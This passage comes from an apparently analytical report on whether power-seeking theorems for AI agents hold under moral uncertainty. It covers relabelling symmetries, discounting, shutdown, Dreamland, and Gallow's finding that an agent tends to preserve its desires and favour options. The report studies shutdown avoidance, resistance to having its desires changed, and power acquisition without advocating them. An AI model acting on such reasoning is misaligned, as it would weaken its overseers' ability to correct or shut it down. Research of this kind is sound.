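Turner's sufficient condition for an environmental symmetry to carry over to features is that swapping the states and then reading off their features always gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the features. When this condition holds, the usual theorems apply to the weights. It holds in the grid world because swapping the triangle's square with the circle's has the same effect as swapping the features "triangle" and "circle".

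It can easily fail for moral features. Suppose we score the three outcomes in our example as follows.

| Outcome | Welfare | Rights violations |
|---|---|---|
| A (by Settle) | 1 | 0 |
| B (by Acquire) | 3 | 1 |
| C (by Acquire) | 4 | 2 |

Swapping the two features of A gives a welfare of 0 and one violation. Neither B nor C has those features, so Acquire contains no feature-level copy of Settle. Under a theory that gives 1 to each unit of welfare and −3 to each violation, A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth −2, so Settle is best. If we swap the weights, A is worth −3, B −8 and C −10, so Settle is still best. Few people would take the swapped theory seriously, but counting it doesn't help the case for Acquire. If we instead relabelled the outcomes and ignored their features, Acquire would be best in four of the six possible orders.

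The condition holds if A promotes only equality, B only welfare and C only liberty, all to the same degree. So the theorems are more likely to apply to agents uncertain about which of several distinct goods to promote than to agents uncertain about whether a gain in welfare can justify a wrong. Decisions about acquiring power often involve the second kind of uncertainty, because acquiring power tends to change several morally important features together.

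### Theories about history

Many theories also value states for how they came about, which an MDP can represent only if its states record the past.

The extreme case is a state that records every action so far. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, so the environment is a tree. Suppose the agent always has two actions, transitions are deterministic, and the log keeps growing even when the agent's actions have no effect. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible logs, half beginning with Settle and half with Acquire. Each log that begins with Settle can be swapped with the log that begins with Acquire and is otherwise the same. The two actions therefore offer equivalent options, and as many relabellings of the rewards favour Settle as favour Acquire. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across the tree, both actions also lead to the same POWER.

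Some readers of Turner's work object that it seems odd for adding a log, which changes nothing else about the world, to remove the tendency to seek power. They add that many environments already contain such a log, because we could in principle infer the whole past from the present state. Turner agrees that the tendency disappears for most reward functions on the unrolled tree. He replies that the rewards we started with would not depend on the log, so they would still favour the same actions. He also regards the log as unrealistic because, unlike a security camera, it would go on recording an agent's choices after the agent was destroyed.

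Turner's explanation depends on what the history contains. If goals can depend on an agent's past actions, they can reward any sequence of actions, including one that starts with the agent getting itself killed. If they can depend only on what the agent has observed, the tendency to stay alive returns and is strong. Suppose an agent can shut down now and see nothing further, or stay running and choose between two observations at each of the next nine steps. Shutdown leads to one possible history, and survival leads to 512. Turner classes the tendency as moderate for goals that depend only on states.

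A moral theory can concern the agent's own actions, such as whether it has lied, or the course of events, such as whether people in general got what they deserved. A powerful agent could influence the course of events in many ways.

Still, nobody's credences are spread evenly over every possible view about every possible history. Actual theories tend to use only a few facts about the past. If the only relevant fact is whether the agent broke a promise, the tree reduces to two versions of each outcome, one with the promise kept and one with it broken. As in the case of rights, the symmetry then depends on whether the features match up, which they don't if acquiring power breaks the promise and settling keeps it.

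### Cycles, reversible actions and chance

Critics in forum discussions have objected that the theorems do not apply to environments with cycles, reversible actions, or irregular chance. Real moral decisions usually involve at least one of these. The conditions in the paper by Turner and colleagues only partly support each objection.

Their main example contains cycles, since an agent can move back and forth between R1 and R2, and Proposition 6.9 applies to it. Theorem 6.13 also allows cycles but restricts how they overlap. Suppose an agent's only long-run possibilities were to alternate between A and B, between B and C, or between C and A. The theorem could not compare any two of these patterns, because both share a state with the third. Critics also say the theorems fail when only the less powerful action leads to a cycle of a certain length. They are right if that cycle is the best option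 for some reward function, because relabelling states cannot turn a cycle of three states into a cycle of two.

The effect of reversibility depends on which action the agent can reverse. Suppose it can return to the start from the waiting state but not from the resource-rich state. Nothing after Acquire matches the option of going back and forth between the start and the waiting state, so Acquire contains no copy of Settle. This makes sense because an agent that settles could now acquire later. If the agent can return only from the resource-rich state, the copy is still there, and Proposition 6.9 still applies. An agent that acquires would then lose little but time, because it could go back and settle.

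Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can depend on a reversible step. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

difference in POWER ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the two states differ in POWER by at most 0.01. This bound holds for every distribution over rewards, including the agent's own credences, so it doesn't rely on relabelling. A farsighted agent that could give up power as easily as gain it would have hardly any reason to care which it did first.

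Proposition 6.9's conclusion about which of two actions is likelier to be optimal requires that no third action lead to the same states, so it doesn't apply if the agent can stay at the start and decide later, or can reach those states by some other route. Turner remarks that going to the airport is useful for reaching many places, but not for someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere. Similarly, a founder who could persuade an existing foundation to support whichever cause proved best would have less need to build her own.

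A disagreement about shutdown shows why it matters whether a result is about the actions agents take or the states they end up in. A critic described a chain of five states in which an agent can stay where it is or move on, but never go back. The last state is equivalent to shutdown. With independent and identically distributed rewards, there is a 4/5 chance that the best state is ahead of the first, so most farsighted agents immediately give up an option for good. Turner replied that most of them still end up somewhere other than the last state, as Theorem 6.13 implies. Both points are right, but only Turner's is about where agents end up. When a morally uncertain agent has just learned which moral theory is correct, that theory may recommend giving up options.

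Turner and colleagues say more about actions when an agent faces a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run possibilities and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Committing a bequest might be such a fork, but taking a job that one could leave next month probably isn't.

The most serious objection concerns chance. A relabelling rearranges states without changing probabilities. One critic imagined an action that causes immediate death with a probability of 0.7515746. If that exact probability appears nowhere after the other action, no relabelling can produce a copy. The critic added that Pac-Man avoids the problem only because its ghosts move predictably whenever they can kill the player. The paper concedes that irregular randomness can make the symmetry hard to satisfy, and leaves "almost similar"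 sets of options to future work. Turner expects environments that almost have the right symmetry to almost obey the theorems, though he has only sketched an argument for this.

In the example, suppose Settle reaches A with probability 0.90, Acquire reaches B or C with probability 0.90, and each attempt otherwise ends in the same worthless failure state. Acquire then contains an exact copy of Settle's long-run possibilities. Raising Settle's chance of success to 0.95 removes the exact copy, but it adds at most 0.05 to Settle's average reward under any theory with values between 0 and 1. So the change can't reverse the preference of any agent that favoured Acquire by more than 0.05, and the count of relabellings can change only among agents that were close to indifferent.

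An agent that knows its credences also doesn't need the theorem. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, Settle is now worth 0.38. Acquire is worth 0.54 with full learning and 0.315 with none, so the agent should choose Acquire if its chance of learning the correct theory in time is above about 0.29. Irregular chance changes this threshold but not the method of comparison.

### Dreamland

Thorstad raises a problem for the theorems even where their conditions hold. In the main example of Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down for good. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that could each be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in either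 room, so the theorems now imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland at least as much as entering a room.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could avoid the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. He sympathises with this second reply, but points out that defenders who use it must give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

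*MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* considers a similar challenge, in which death opens up "5 googolplex" choices. It concedes that optimal policies would tend to die immediately if that were true. It replies that the claim is false, which we can check because an agent's design and the workings of its environment determine which states there are. This answers someone who merely redescribes death as a large set of states, but not Thorstad, who proposes to build the extra states.

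We can build a Dreamland into our example by replacing A with ten versions that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts. If every outcome has an independent uniform reward, the probability that a farsighted agent does best by acquiring falls from 2/3 to 1/6. For the earlier agent with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, T1 assigns 1 to every version of A, while T2 and T3 assign 0 to all of them, so Settle and Acquire are worth the same as before, with or without learning.

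The problem therefore doesn't arise if each theory values all of Dreamland's states equally, even if the theories disagree about how good Dreamland is. Approximate equality works almost as well. If each theory's values for these states differ by at most 0.01, the freedom to choose among them adds at most 0.01 to an agent's average reward.

But as Thorstad says, an agent that escapes this way no longer relies on the count of relabelled states. Relabelling T1's rewards state by state would spread them across all twelve outcomes, including B and C. To restore the original result, we have to count all ten versions of A as a single feature. Acquire then offers two distinct features again, while Settle offers one.

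The same correction applies to the outcomes that power makes available. If the resource-rich state led to five hundred versions of B that no theory distinguished, the extra versions would add nothing to the value of Acquire. An agent with great resources might have very many possible futures but only a few that its moral theories treat differently.

Dreamland would give the agent options if the theories distinguished between its states. Suppose T2 ranks contemplation above everything else, and one part of Dreamland is as good for contemplation as B is. An agent that would learn the correct theory on arrival could then satisfy either T1 or T2 there. Settle would be worth 0.75 to it, compared with 0.60 for Acquire.

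## Whether the moral theories look far enough ahead

The waiting state makes the routes through Settle and Acquire take the same number of steps. In practice, power usually takes longer to obtain than a modest alternative. The founder of the charity could commit her bequest to one cause this week, but she might need years to build an institution that could serve two others. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much weight her moral theories give to later outcomes. The calculations below are new to this report unless a source is cited.

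### How long a detour is worth taking

Suppose we put k extra states between the start and the resource-rich state, none of which has any value on any theory. Settle still reaches A after two steps, while Acquire now reaches B or C after k + 2. If the agent has a credence of 1/3 in each theory and will learn the correct one in time, the two actions are worth

Settle: (1/3) × γ²/(1 − γ)

Acquire: (2/3) × γᵏ⁺²/(1 − γ)

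Acquire is better only if γᵏ is greater than 1/2, so the detour must end before discounting halves the weight of reward. The detour can last at most 6 steps at γ = 0.9 and at most 68 at γ = 0.99. If each step is a year, a 68-step detour would take most of a human lifetime.

When the credences are less even, the longest worthwhile detour is shorter. At 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, γᵏ must exceed 2/3, so k can be at most 3 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.99. A detour also means the agent must be more likely to learn the correct theory in time for Acquire to be better. With those credences and γ = 0.99, the probability must exceed about 0.56 for a 20-step detour, compared with 0.2 for no detour, but the extra steps might give the agent more time to learn.

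None of this changes what My Favourite Option recommends. T2 gives value only to B, so it favours Acquire however long the route is, and T3 does the same because of C. An agent that follows this rule would therefore choose Acquire even if the detour took a million steps and γ were 0.5.

### Why the broadest results assume average reward

The extra states also remove the symmetry that the relabelling argument depends on. At a discount factor below 1, a copy has to match the original step by step, and no relabelling turns a route of two steps into one of k + 2, so Proposition 6.9 no longer applies. Theorem 6.13 still applies, because an agent that maximises average reward is indifferent to any finite delay. Few environments have powerful and modest routes of the same length, which is why the results with the widest application assume average reward.

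The tendency disappears at the other extreme, γ = 0. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent then goes to whichever next state has the most reward, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed, left and right are equally likely to be best in their main example.

The continuity result extends the average-reward results about POWER to discount factors close enough to 1, but how close they must be depends on the environment. With equal credences, the first state on the longer Acquire route has a POWER of (2/3)γᵏ, and the waiting state has 1/3. Acquire leads to more POWER only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.933 when k is 10, 0.9931 when k is 100, and 0.9993 when k is 1,000. For any discount factor below 1, Acquire leads to less POWER if the route is long enough.

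Continuity helps even less in determining which action is optimal. Suppose we lengthen the Settle route instead, by adding ten more waiting states, and take the orbit of a reward function that gives 1 to a single state. With average reward, Acquire is better for two members of the orbit, Settle is better for one, and the actions tie for the other 13. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, however close to 1, Settle is better for 12 members and Acquire for 3, because rewarding any one of the 11 waiting states favours Settle. Any theorem connecting the average-reward and discounted cases would therefore have to exclude goals that depend on merely passing through a state.

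Some moral theories do supply goals like that. If the founder promised to spend this summer with a sick friend, what matters under a theory of promises is where she is this summer, however long the future is.

### What different theories imply about time

Ecoffet and Lehman allow each moral theory its own discount factor and suggest, without testing it, that different theories may imply different ways of discounting. The table shows how long a detour could be under several treatments of time, if the agent has equal credences, will learn the correct theory, and applies the same treatment to T1, T2 and T3.

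| Treatment of time | Longest detour for which Acquire is better |
|---|---|
| Only the next step matters (γ = 0) | None, since the two actions tie |
| Each step of delay reduces value by 10% (γ = 0.9) | 6 steps |
| Each step of delay reduces value by 1% (γ = 0.99) | 68 steps |
| Full weight until the people now alive have died, with A available for 40 steps before then | 19 steps |
| Full weight for ever, with A available for 1,000 steps before the world ends | 499 steps |
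| Average reward over an unlimited future | No limit |

An impartial consequentialist without pure time preference gives a benefit the same weight whenever it occurs. It resembles the average-reward agent in this respect, but the two differ if the future is finite. The consequentialist adds up the value of all the steps, so each step spent on the detour loses a step of good outcomes. It should accept a detour only if the detour takes less than half the time that A would have lasted. If the future is infinite, the totals may be infinite too, and comparing them then requires a further rule. Average reward is one such rule, but an impartial consequentialist doesn't have to adopt it.

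Some theories discount later benefits just because they are later. Weitzman (1998) observes in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that a constant rate makes a cataclysm 400 years from now much less important than one 300 years from now, though almost nobody feels this way. At 1% a year, the later cataclysm counts for about 37% as much as the earlier one. At 10% a year, it counts for less than 0.01% as much.

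The discount factor is harder to choose for theories about present duties, but γ = 0 is a fair approximation if a theory requires the agent to keep its promises today rather than maximise the number it keeps over its lifetime. Such a theory gives no value to later power. It counts against Acquire if the first step breaks a promise and is otherwise neutral. An agent might therefore place most of its credence in such theories and still seek power, because the theories that do look ahead would determine its choice.

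A constant discount factor doesn't fit views centred on existing people. These views may give everyone now alive full weight for decades, then no weight to anything after the last of them has died. For a founder who holds such a view, an institution that takes fifty years to build may come too late for most of the people she wants to help.

### The wrongs that average reward leaves out

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to acquire power, and at each step does something that all its theories value at −1,000. The total is −100,000, which averages −0.1 per step over a million steps and −0.0001 over a billion. In the limit, the average is zero. An agent that maximises average reward will therefore acquire power for any lasting advantage, however small, because no finite series of wrongs lowers its long-run average.

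Finite benefits disappear in the same way. Alice's bed nets would protect children for two years, which adds nothing to an average over an unlimited future unless the effects last forever. So an agent that judges outcomes by this average has no reason to help anyone while it gains power.

Discounting restores the cost of these wrongs, but less of it the more farsighted the agent is. Take the original example with no detour, equal credences and full learning, and let every theory assign a penalty of x to the resource-rich state. Acquire is then better only if

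x < γ/(3(1 − γ))

The limit is 3 at γ = 0.9, 33 at γ = 0.99 and 333 at γ = 0.999, in units where a single step in the right outcome is worth 1. Many people who believe in moral constraints would object to any such exchange rate. They don't think a betrayal becomes more acceptable because its benefits last longer.

It is hard to avoid both extremes. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that if utilities are bounded and every generation has positive weight, some finite series of early generations decides what happens for all time. With average reward, no finite series of generations has any influence. He cites a proposal by Chichilnisky that gives weight to both the early generations and the infinite average. For example, an agent that gives half its weight to average reward and half to discounted reward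 at γ = 0.99, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale, would acquire in the example above only if the penalty were below about 67. A finite wrong can then outweigh a permanent benefit, although the agent still gives some weight to the endless future.

### Losing power before using it

Power can also disappear before the agent uses it. The founder may die, her trustees may take over, or a new government may seize the endowment. Suppose there is a chance h of losing everything at each of the k extra steps, and that Settle carries no such risk. Acquire is then better only if

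(γ(1 − h))ᵏ > 1/2

At γ = 0.99, a 2% risk per step reduces the longest worthwhile detour from 68 steps to 22.

This risk matters even to an agent that maximises average reward, because it lowers the chance of reaching B or C. With the same 2% risk, such an agent should accept a detour of at most 34 steps. Theorem 6.13 also no longer applies, because Settle is certain to lead to A, while Acquire might not lead to B or C. So the conclusion that delay never matters holds only if acquiring power is safe and the moral theories give enough weight to the distant future.

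If a catastrophe could end everything at any step, whatever the agent has done, the risk lowers the discount factor equally for both routes. A theory with no pure time preference would then work much like one that discounts, and at a 1% risk per step it would have the same limit of 68 steps.

### Theories with different discount factors

POWER uses a single discount factor γ for every reward function in the distribution, so the theorems as stated don't cover an agent whose theories discount at different rates. But if the agent will learn which theory is correct, part of the relabelling argument still works. Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require the copy to match at every discount factor, so the pairing argument holds for each theory at its own γ. We can then combine the theories as before.

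Without learning, the problem is more serious. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness (MEC) was equivalent to one with a single averaged reward function, but only because its theories shared a discount factor. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories that value the same things and differ only in γ, which is 0.5 for one and 0.99 for the other. A benefit after t steps has an average weight of

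(0.5ᵗ + 0.99ᵗ)/2

The first step of delay multiplies value by 0.745, the second by about 0.826 and the tenth by about 0.989, so no single γ fits. If we used 0.745 throughout, a benefit ten steps away would have a weight of about 0.05 instead of the correct weight of about 0.45.

Weitzman derived the general result for uncertainty about future interest rates. He showed that we should average the possible discount *factors*, not the rates. The overall rate for a given date is then an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability multiplied by its discount factor for that date. Compound interest shrinks the discount factors of the high-rate scenarios fastest, so the lowest possible rate eventually has all the weight. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) report in *Declining Discount Rates* that the UK and France have adopted declining discount rates for evaluating public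 projects, an approach that developed from Weitzman's work.

The same arithmetic applies when the uncertainty is about moral theories instead of interest rates. An agent's decisions about the distant future will follow its most patient theory, even if it has little credence in that theory. But this result depends on the form of discounting. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) considers hyperbolic discounting, under which the rate falls over time. In that case the long-run rate is the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the possible rates. With equal chances of 0.1 and 1, for example, it is about 0.18, so the higher rate still has some influence.

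Patient theories also have more at stake in total. A value of 1 at every step adds up to 2 at γ = 0.5 and to 100 at γ = 0.99. Suppose the agent is unsure which of these discount factors is right and has a credence of 1/3 in each of T1, T2 and T3 whichever it is. With full learning, it accepts a detour of up to 68 steps, the same limit as if it were certain that γ = 0.99. If we multiply each view's values by 1 − γ, so that this total is 1 for both, the limit falls to 46. We have no obvious reason to prefer either scale.

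Giving more influence to patient theories does not always favour acquiring power. If T1 has a discount factor of 0.99 while T2 and T3 have 0.5, then at equal credences Settle is worth 98 times as much as Acquire, even with full learning, because T1, the only patient theory, favours A.

The imbalance has no upper limit. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that when the rate of pure time preference is uncertain, even an infinitesimal probability of rates near zero can make the expected harm from climate change approach infinity. Similarly, if a morally uncertain agent spread its credence evenly over every γ from 0 to 1, a permanent benefit would have infinite expected value under MEC because of the discount factors very close to 1.

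### Plans that the agent will not carry out

When theories discount at different rates, an agent may make a plan and later abandon it, even though it has learned nothing new. Pitis gives an example in which an agent can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with γ = 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with γ = 0.9. If the two objectives are added, working for ever is worth 3.00, and playing once before working for ever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever, which is worth only 1.00.

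Gathering power is vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose an agent has resources that grow by 5% per step for 20 steps, and spending them produces a single benefit equal to the amount spent. The agent has equal credence in discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99. Spending immediately is worth 1 and waiting 20 steps is worth about 1.09, so it decides to wait. After three steps, waiting for the other 17 is worth only about 0.97 times as much as spending at once, so it spends. By its original standard, this outcome is worth about 0.63, less than if it had spent immediately. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates (2023)* studies such decisions about when to stop and looks for rules that account for these changes of mind.

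The difficulty also arises outside MEC. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider a group whose members discount at different rates. They prove that any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must be time-inconsistent unless it follows one member. They suggest that the members could also be different motives within one person, which is close to the case of a single agent with several moral theories. An agent that followed only its favourite theory would avoid the inconsistency, at least while its credences stayed the same.

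Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the result depends on keeping the same weights at every date. They show that a weighted sum of utilities is time-consistent if each member's weight is multiplied by that member's discount factor at every step and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example above, the patient theory's weight would rise from 0.50 to about 0.89 after three steps, and the agent would continue to wait. Pitis reaches the same rule for artificial agents with several objectives. He also shows that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent the combined objective, because the agent must track how far the weights have shifted.

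We can choose weights that change in this way for a group, but a morally uncertain agent's weights are its credences, and it seems wrong to become more confident in a theory just because time has passed. The agent could instead keep its credences and measure all delays from a fixed starting date, which Millner and Heal show is equivalent. But if a theory gives priority to the present, "the present" presumably refers to the time when the agent acts, not the day it first made a plan.

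A practical alternative is for the founder to divide the bequest between her theories in proportion to her credences, spending the impatient theories' shares now and investing the patient theories' shares. Only the patient share would then accumulate power. Millner and Heal give the example of identical twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune together. A time-consistent planner can give each twin her share and never redivide the money. The founder would likewise have to resist dividing the money equally again ten years later, when the patient share was larger, just because her credences were still equal. But unlike the planner, she might have a good reason to reconsider, since by then she could have learned more about which theory is right.

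## Which credence distributions "most" covers

The founder has to choose using her current credences, even if she learns more later. The power-seeking theorems describe most distributions over reward functions, and her distribution may not be one of them. The calculations and arguments below are new unless a source is given.

### Two things to count

Suppose an agent has credences of 0.7 in T1, 0.2 in T2 and 0.1 in T3, and will learn the correct theory when it reaches the waiting state or the resource-rich state. Settle is worth 0.7 to the agent and Acquire is worth 0.3, so it should settle.

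Relabelling the outcomes rearranges these credences. One relabelling moves the 70% credence from A to B, so the agent is now 70% confident that B is the valuable outcome. If we keep the starting state and the two intermediate states at credence 0, there are six arrangements.

| Credence that A is the valuable outcome | Number of relabellings | Settle | Acquire | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
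| 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Settle |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Acquire |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Acquire |

Acquire is better in four of the six relabellings, as the theorems lead us to expect, but the actual agent's credences match one of the other two. The theorems compare numbers of distributions and don't measure how much of an agent's credence favours Acquire, which for this agent is only 30%. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the share favouring Acquire is 60%, but Acquire is better in all six relabellings because no theory has more than half the credence.

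Most distributions like that of the agent with 0.7 in T1 favour acquiring, but this gives the agent no reason to think its own does, because it knows which credence it gave each theory. If it had forgotten, the inference would make sense. It could then treat the six arrangements as equally likely, which amounts to a credence of 1/3 in each theory and gives Acquire an expected value of 2/3.

### When the result holds for the agent itself

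For some agents, we can skip the majority altogether. Let D be the agent's credences, and let φ be a swap of states that turns everything available at state s′ into something available at state s. Write φD for the relabelled credences. At any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1,

POWER(s′, D) ≤ POWER(s, φD) = POWER(s, D)

The first step applies the pairing argument to each theory. POWER leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, but this doesn't affect the argument because the swap also exchanges s′ with s. The second step holds if φD equals D, meaning that the agent has as much credence in each theory as in its relabelled version. In that case, s has at least as much POWER as s′ under the agent's own credences.

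The credences have to stay unchanged under only one swap, which is a much weaker condition than full symmetry. In Turner and colleagues' main example, the swap exchanges the left room's states with the right room's and leaves the terminal state in place. So even if an agent is certain that shutdown is the best outcome, R1 has at least as much POWER for it as L1, as long as the agent has no more reason to value the left room than the right.

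The closest published result is Tarsney's theorem about permuted inclusion, which assumes that every relabelling of a utility function is equally likely. When the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs, his proof requires only that this particular relabelling leave the probabilities unchanged. The same condition therefore covers an agent that follows My Favourite Option when choosing between two actions.

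Exact invariance is a lot to ask, but near-invariance nearly suffices. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that turning D into φD means moving an amount δ of credence from some theories to others. Then POWER at s is at least POWER at s′ minus δ. At credences of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, swapping A with B moves 0.02, so Acquire can be worse than Settle by at most 0.02. In fact it is better by 0.28, because this limit ignores the extra route to C. The exact difference is

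Acquire − Settle = c₃ − (c₁ − c₂)

so Acquire is better whenever T1's lead over T2 is smaller than the credence in T3. For the agent with 0.7 in T1, the lead is 0.5 and the credence in T3 is only 0.1.

Invariance isn't necessary either. An agent with credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 is far from meeting the condition, but it has an even stronger reason to acquire because it is fairly sure that B is what matters.

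### Relabelled theories that nobody believes

Moral credences rarely stay the same when we swap arbitrary states. Suppose an environment has ten states, and a guard tortures a prisoner in three of them. One theory assigns 0 to those three states and 1 to the other seven. Its orbit has 120 members, one for each way of choosing which three states get 0. Only the original theory assigns 0 to every state with torture. Each of the other 119 assigns 1 to at least one state with torture and 0 to at least one without. If the torture could happen in any of several rooms, some of these theories condemn it in only one room.

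A person who is deeply unsure about ethics will still give these theories almost no credence. Swapping a state containing torture with a harmless one would therefore change her credences, so the argument above gives her no reason to prefer whichever side has more options.

A quick way to detect such failures is to compare the expected choiceworthiness of the two states in each swapped pair, which must be equal if the swap leaves the credences unchanged. If every theory that the agent takes seriously ranks one state above the other, their expected choiceworthiness differs, so the swap changes the credences. Moral theories agree about many pairs of states. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about whether to lie to a murderer at the door, but both prefer a world in which there is no murderer at the door.

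This agreement need not count against power. If an institution could eradicate a disease that a single grant could only treat, most theories will rank eradication higher. That gives the founder a reason to build the institution, and this reason doesn't depend on any relabelling.

Invariance is most plausible when the agent is unsure which of several distinct goods to promote, as in the earlier case of equality, welfare and liberty. If the agent is about equally confident in two of them, a small δ covers any difference between its credences.

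### Thorstad's objection from motivational inertness

Thorstad thinks that counts of relabellings are little help in predicting how any agent will behave, and calls them motivationally inert. His example uses the same environment of two rooms and a shutdown state. An agent values shutdown at 3, the two states it can choose between in the left room at 2 each, those in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. An agent with the 3 and one of the 1s swapped would go right, and an agent with the 3 and the 2 at L1 swapped would go left. Neither swap affects the original agent, because its values haven't changed.

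The eight numbers in this example have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best in only 321 of them, or 19%. Thorstad's agent has one of those 321 arrangements, so shutdown is strictly best for it.

He then considers a more charitable reading, in which the theorems concern other agents that could easily have existed. On this reading, the agent is lucky to want shutdown, because a slightly different design or training environment would probably have given it one of the other arrangements. Thorstad finds this hard to assess because Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training or how agents learn values, but he doubts it is true of any agent with a reasonable ability to learn.

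In his own example, he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Different parents, genes and upbringing might have changed him in many ways, but he does not think he could easily have valued helping at −100 and robbing at 1. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), a crime would be best in 18 of the 24 relabellings, up from one of two, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

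I think this objection succeeds against anyone who treats the count as a probability. A defender can reply that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's values should start from the count, then move away from it as she learns about the agent's training. On this view, Thorstad's remarks about moral learning are evidence that the members of an orbit are not equally likely. We can work out how much this matters from how unequal they are and how one-sided the count is.

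There is a better but narrower reply if the agent is morally uncertain. Relabellings of its whole set of credences don't affect how it acts, for the reason Thorstad gives, but the theories it has credence in do. Suppose T2 is a relabelling of T1 and the agent has a credence of 0.35 in each. It then weighs T2 as well as T1 when it acts. The invariance condition refers only to the agent's actual credences, so the reply doesn't depend on the claim that the agent could easily have been different. However, the reply covers only theories the agent has credence in. Thorstad presumably has no serious credence in a theory that recommends robbing old ladies, so he has no reason to keep robbery available in case that theory is true.

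### Randomly drawn desires

Counting relabellings is one way to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, and Gallow uses another in *Instrumental Divergence*. In Gallow's model, a superintelligent agent named Sia has desires that assign a number to each way the world could be, and an observer knows almost nothing about these desires. The observer expects every world to satisfy them equally well, and thinks each world is as likely to exceed this expectation by any given amount as to fall short by the same amount. Learning how much Sia values one world gives the observer no information about how much she values another.

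In a one-off decision, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If worlds are detailed enough to include which act she chose, the probability that she will choose any particular act is also at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of acts available. This lower limit is 1/4 for three acts and approaches zero as the number of acts grows.

Gallow nevertheless finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the observer has the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution for Sia's valuation of each world. The spread of the observer's estimates for an act is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds, and 0.5 for an even gamble among four. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best one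 available, and also more likely to be the worst.

Sia also tends to preserve her desires. In Gallow's example, she can choose between a and b with her present desires, or first change them so that she will choose a. Keeping them gets her whichever of two worlds she prefers, while changing them gets her a third world. When her valuations of the three worlds have the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

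The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, Sia might be offered a different prize each day, in a game that ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes, all equally likely to be her favourite, she turns down the first with probability 9/10. Gallow warns against reading this as a bias towards survival or power. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives, the bias can lead her to play. A bias towards an act also doesn't make the act likely, because it may be only somewhat likelier than each of a thousand alternatives.

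Gallow's result about pairs of acts is consistent with the power-seeking theorems, as a reader of the earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, explained in a comment. When an "act" is a whole plan, any two plans are equally likely to be better, but nearly all the plans that could be best may begin with the same first step. For example, settling for A and acquiring for the sake of B are equally likely to be better, but two of the three plans begin with Acquire, so Acquire is the better first step with probability 2/3 if the valuations have the same distribution. Gallow had said earlier in the exchange that such first steps benefit from the number of plans they begin, but that those plans may also leave more to chance, and that it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

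These are an observer's probabilities. If we make them the agent's own moral credences, every act has the same expected value before the agent learns anything, and all three biases disappear. They return if the agent will learn which theory is correct. Let σ be the standard deviation of its estimate of each world's value. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth about 0.56σ more than the average world, while a choice between two even gambles, involving four different worlds in total, is worth about 0.40σ more. So this agent values greater control over what happens even when the number of options stays the same.

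The most persuasive criticism of the draft was about its assumption of independence. Two commenters pointed out that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly, and this is surely right for moral theories. A theory that values a world where a vaccine saves a million people will also value one where it saves a million and one.

Dependence of this kind weakens the case for acquiring power when the outcomes that power makes available resemble each other. Assume that valuations are normally distributed with the same mean and spread, and that those of B and C are independent of A. If the correlation between B and C rises from 0 to 0.8, the probability that Acquire is the better first step falls from 67% to 57%. With perfect correlation it is 50%. Dependence can also favour acquiring power. If A resembled B while C was quite different, the agent would lose little by giving up A.

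Gallow defended the distribution as the most natural one and asked critics to propose a better one. One commenter thought any distribution other than the one produced by actual training would be arbitrary. An observer of AI systems does have to choose a distribution over possible agents, but an agent asking what it ought to do given its own moral uncertainty does not, because its credences already supply the distribution it needs.

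### Theories with one terrible outcome, and theories with one excellent one

Even full symmetry between outcomes doesn't determine which position is more powerful for an agent. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two positions, which works as follows with four outcomes.

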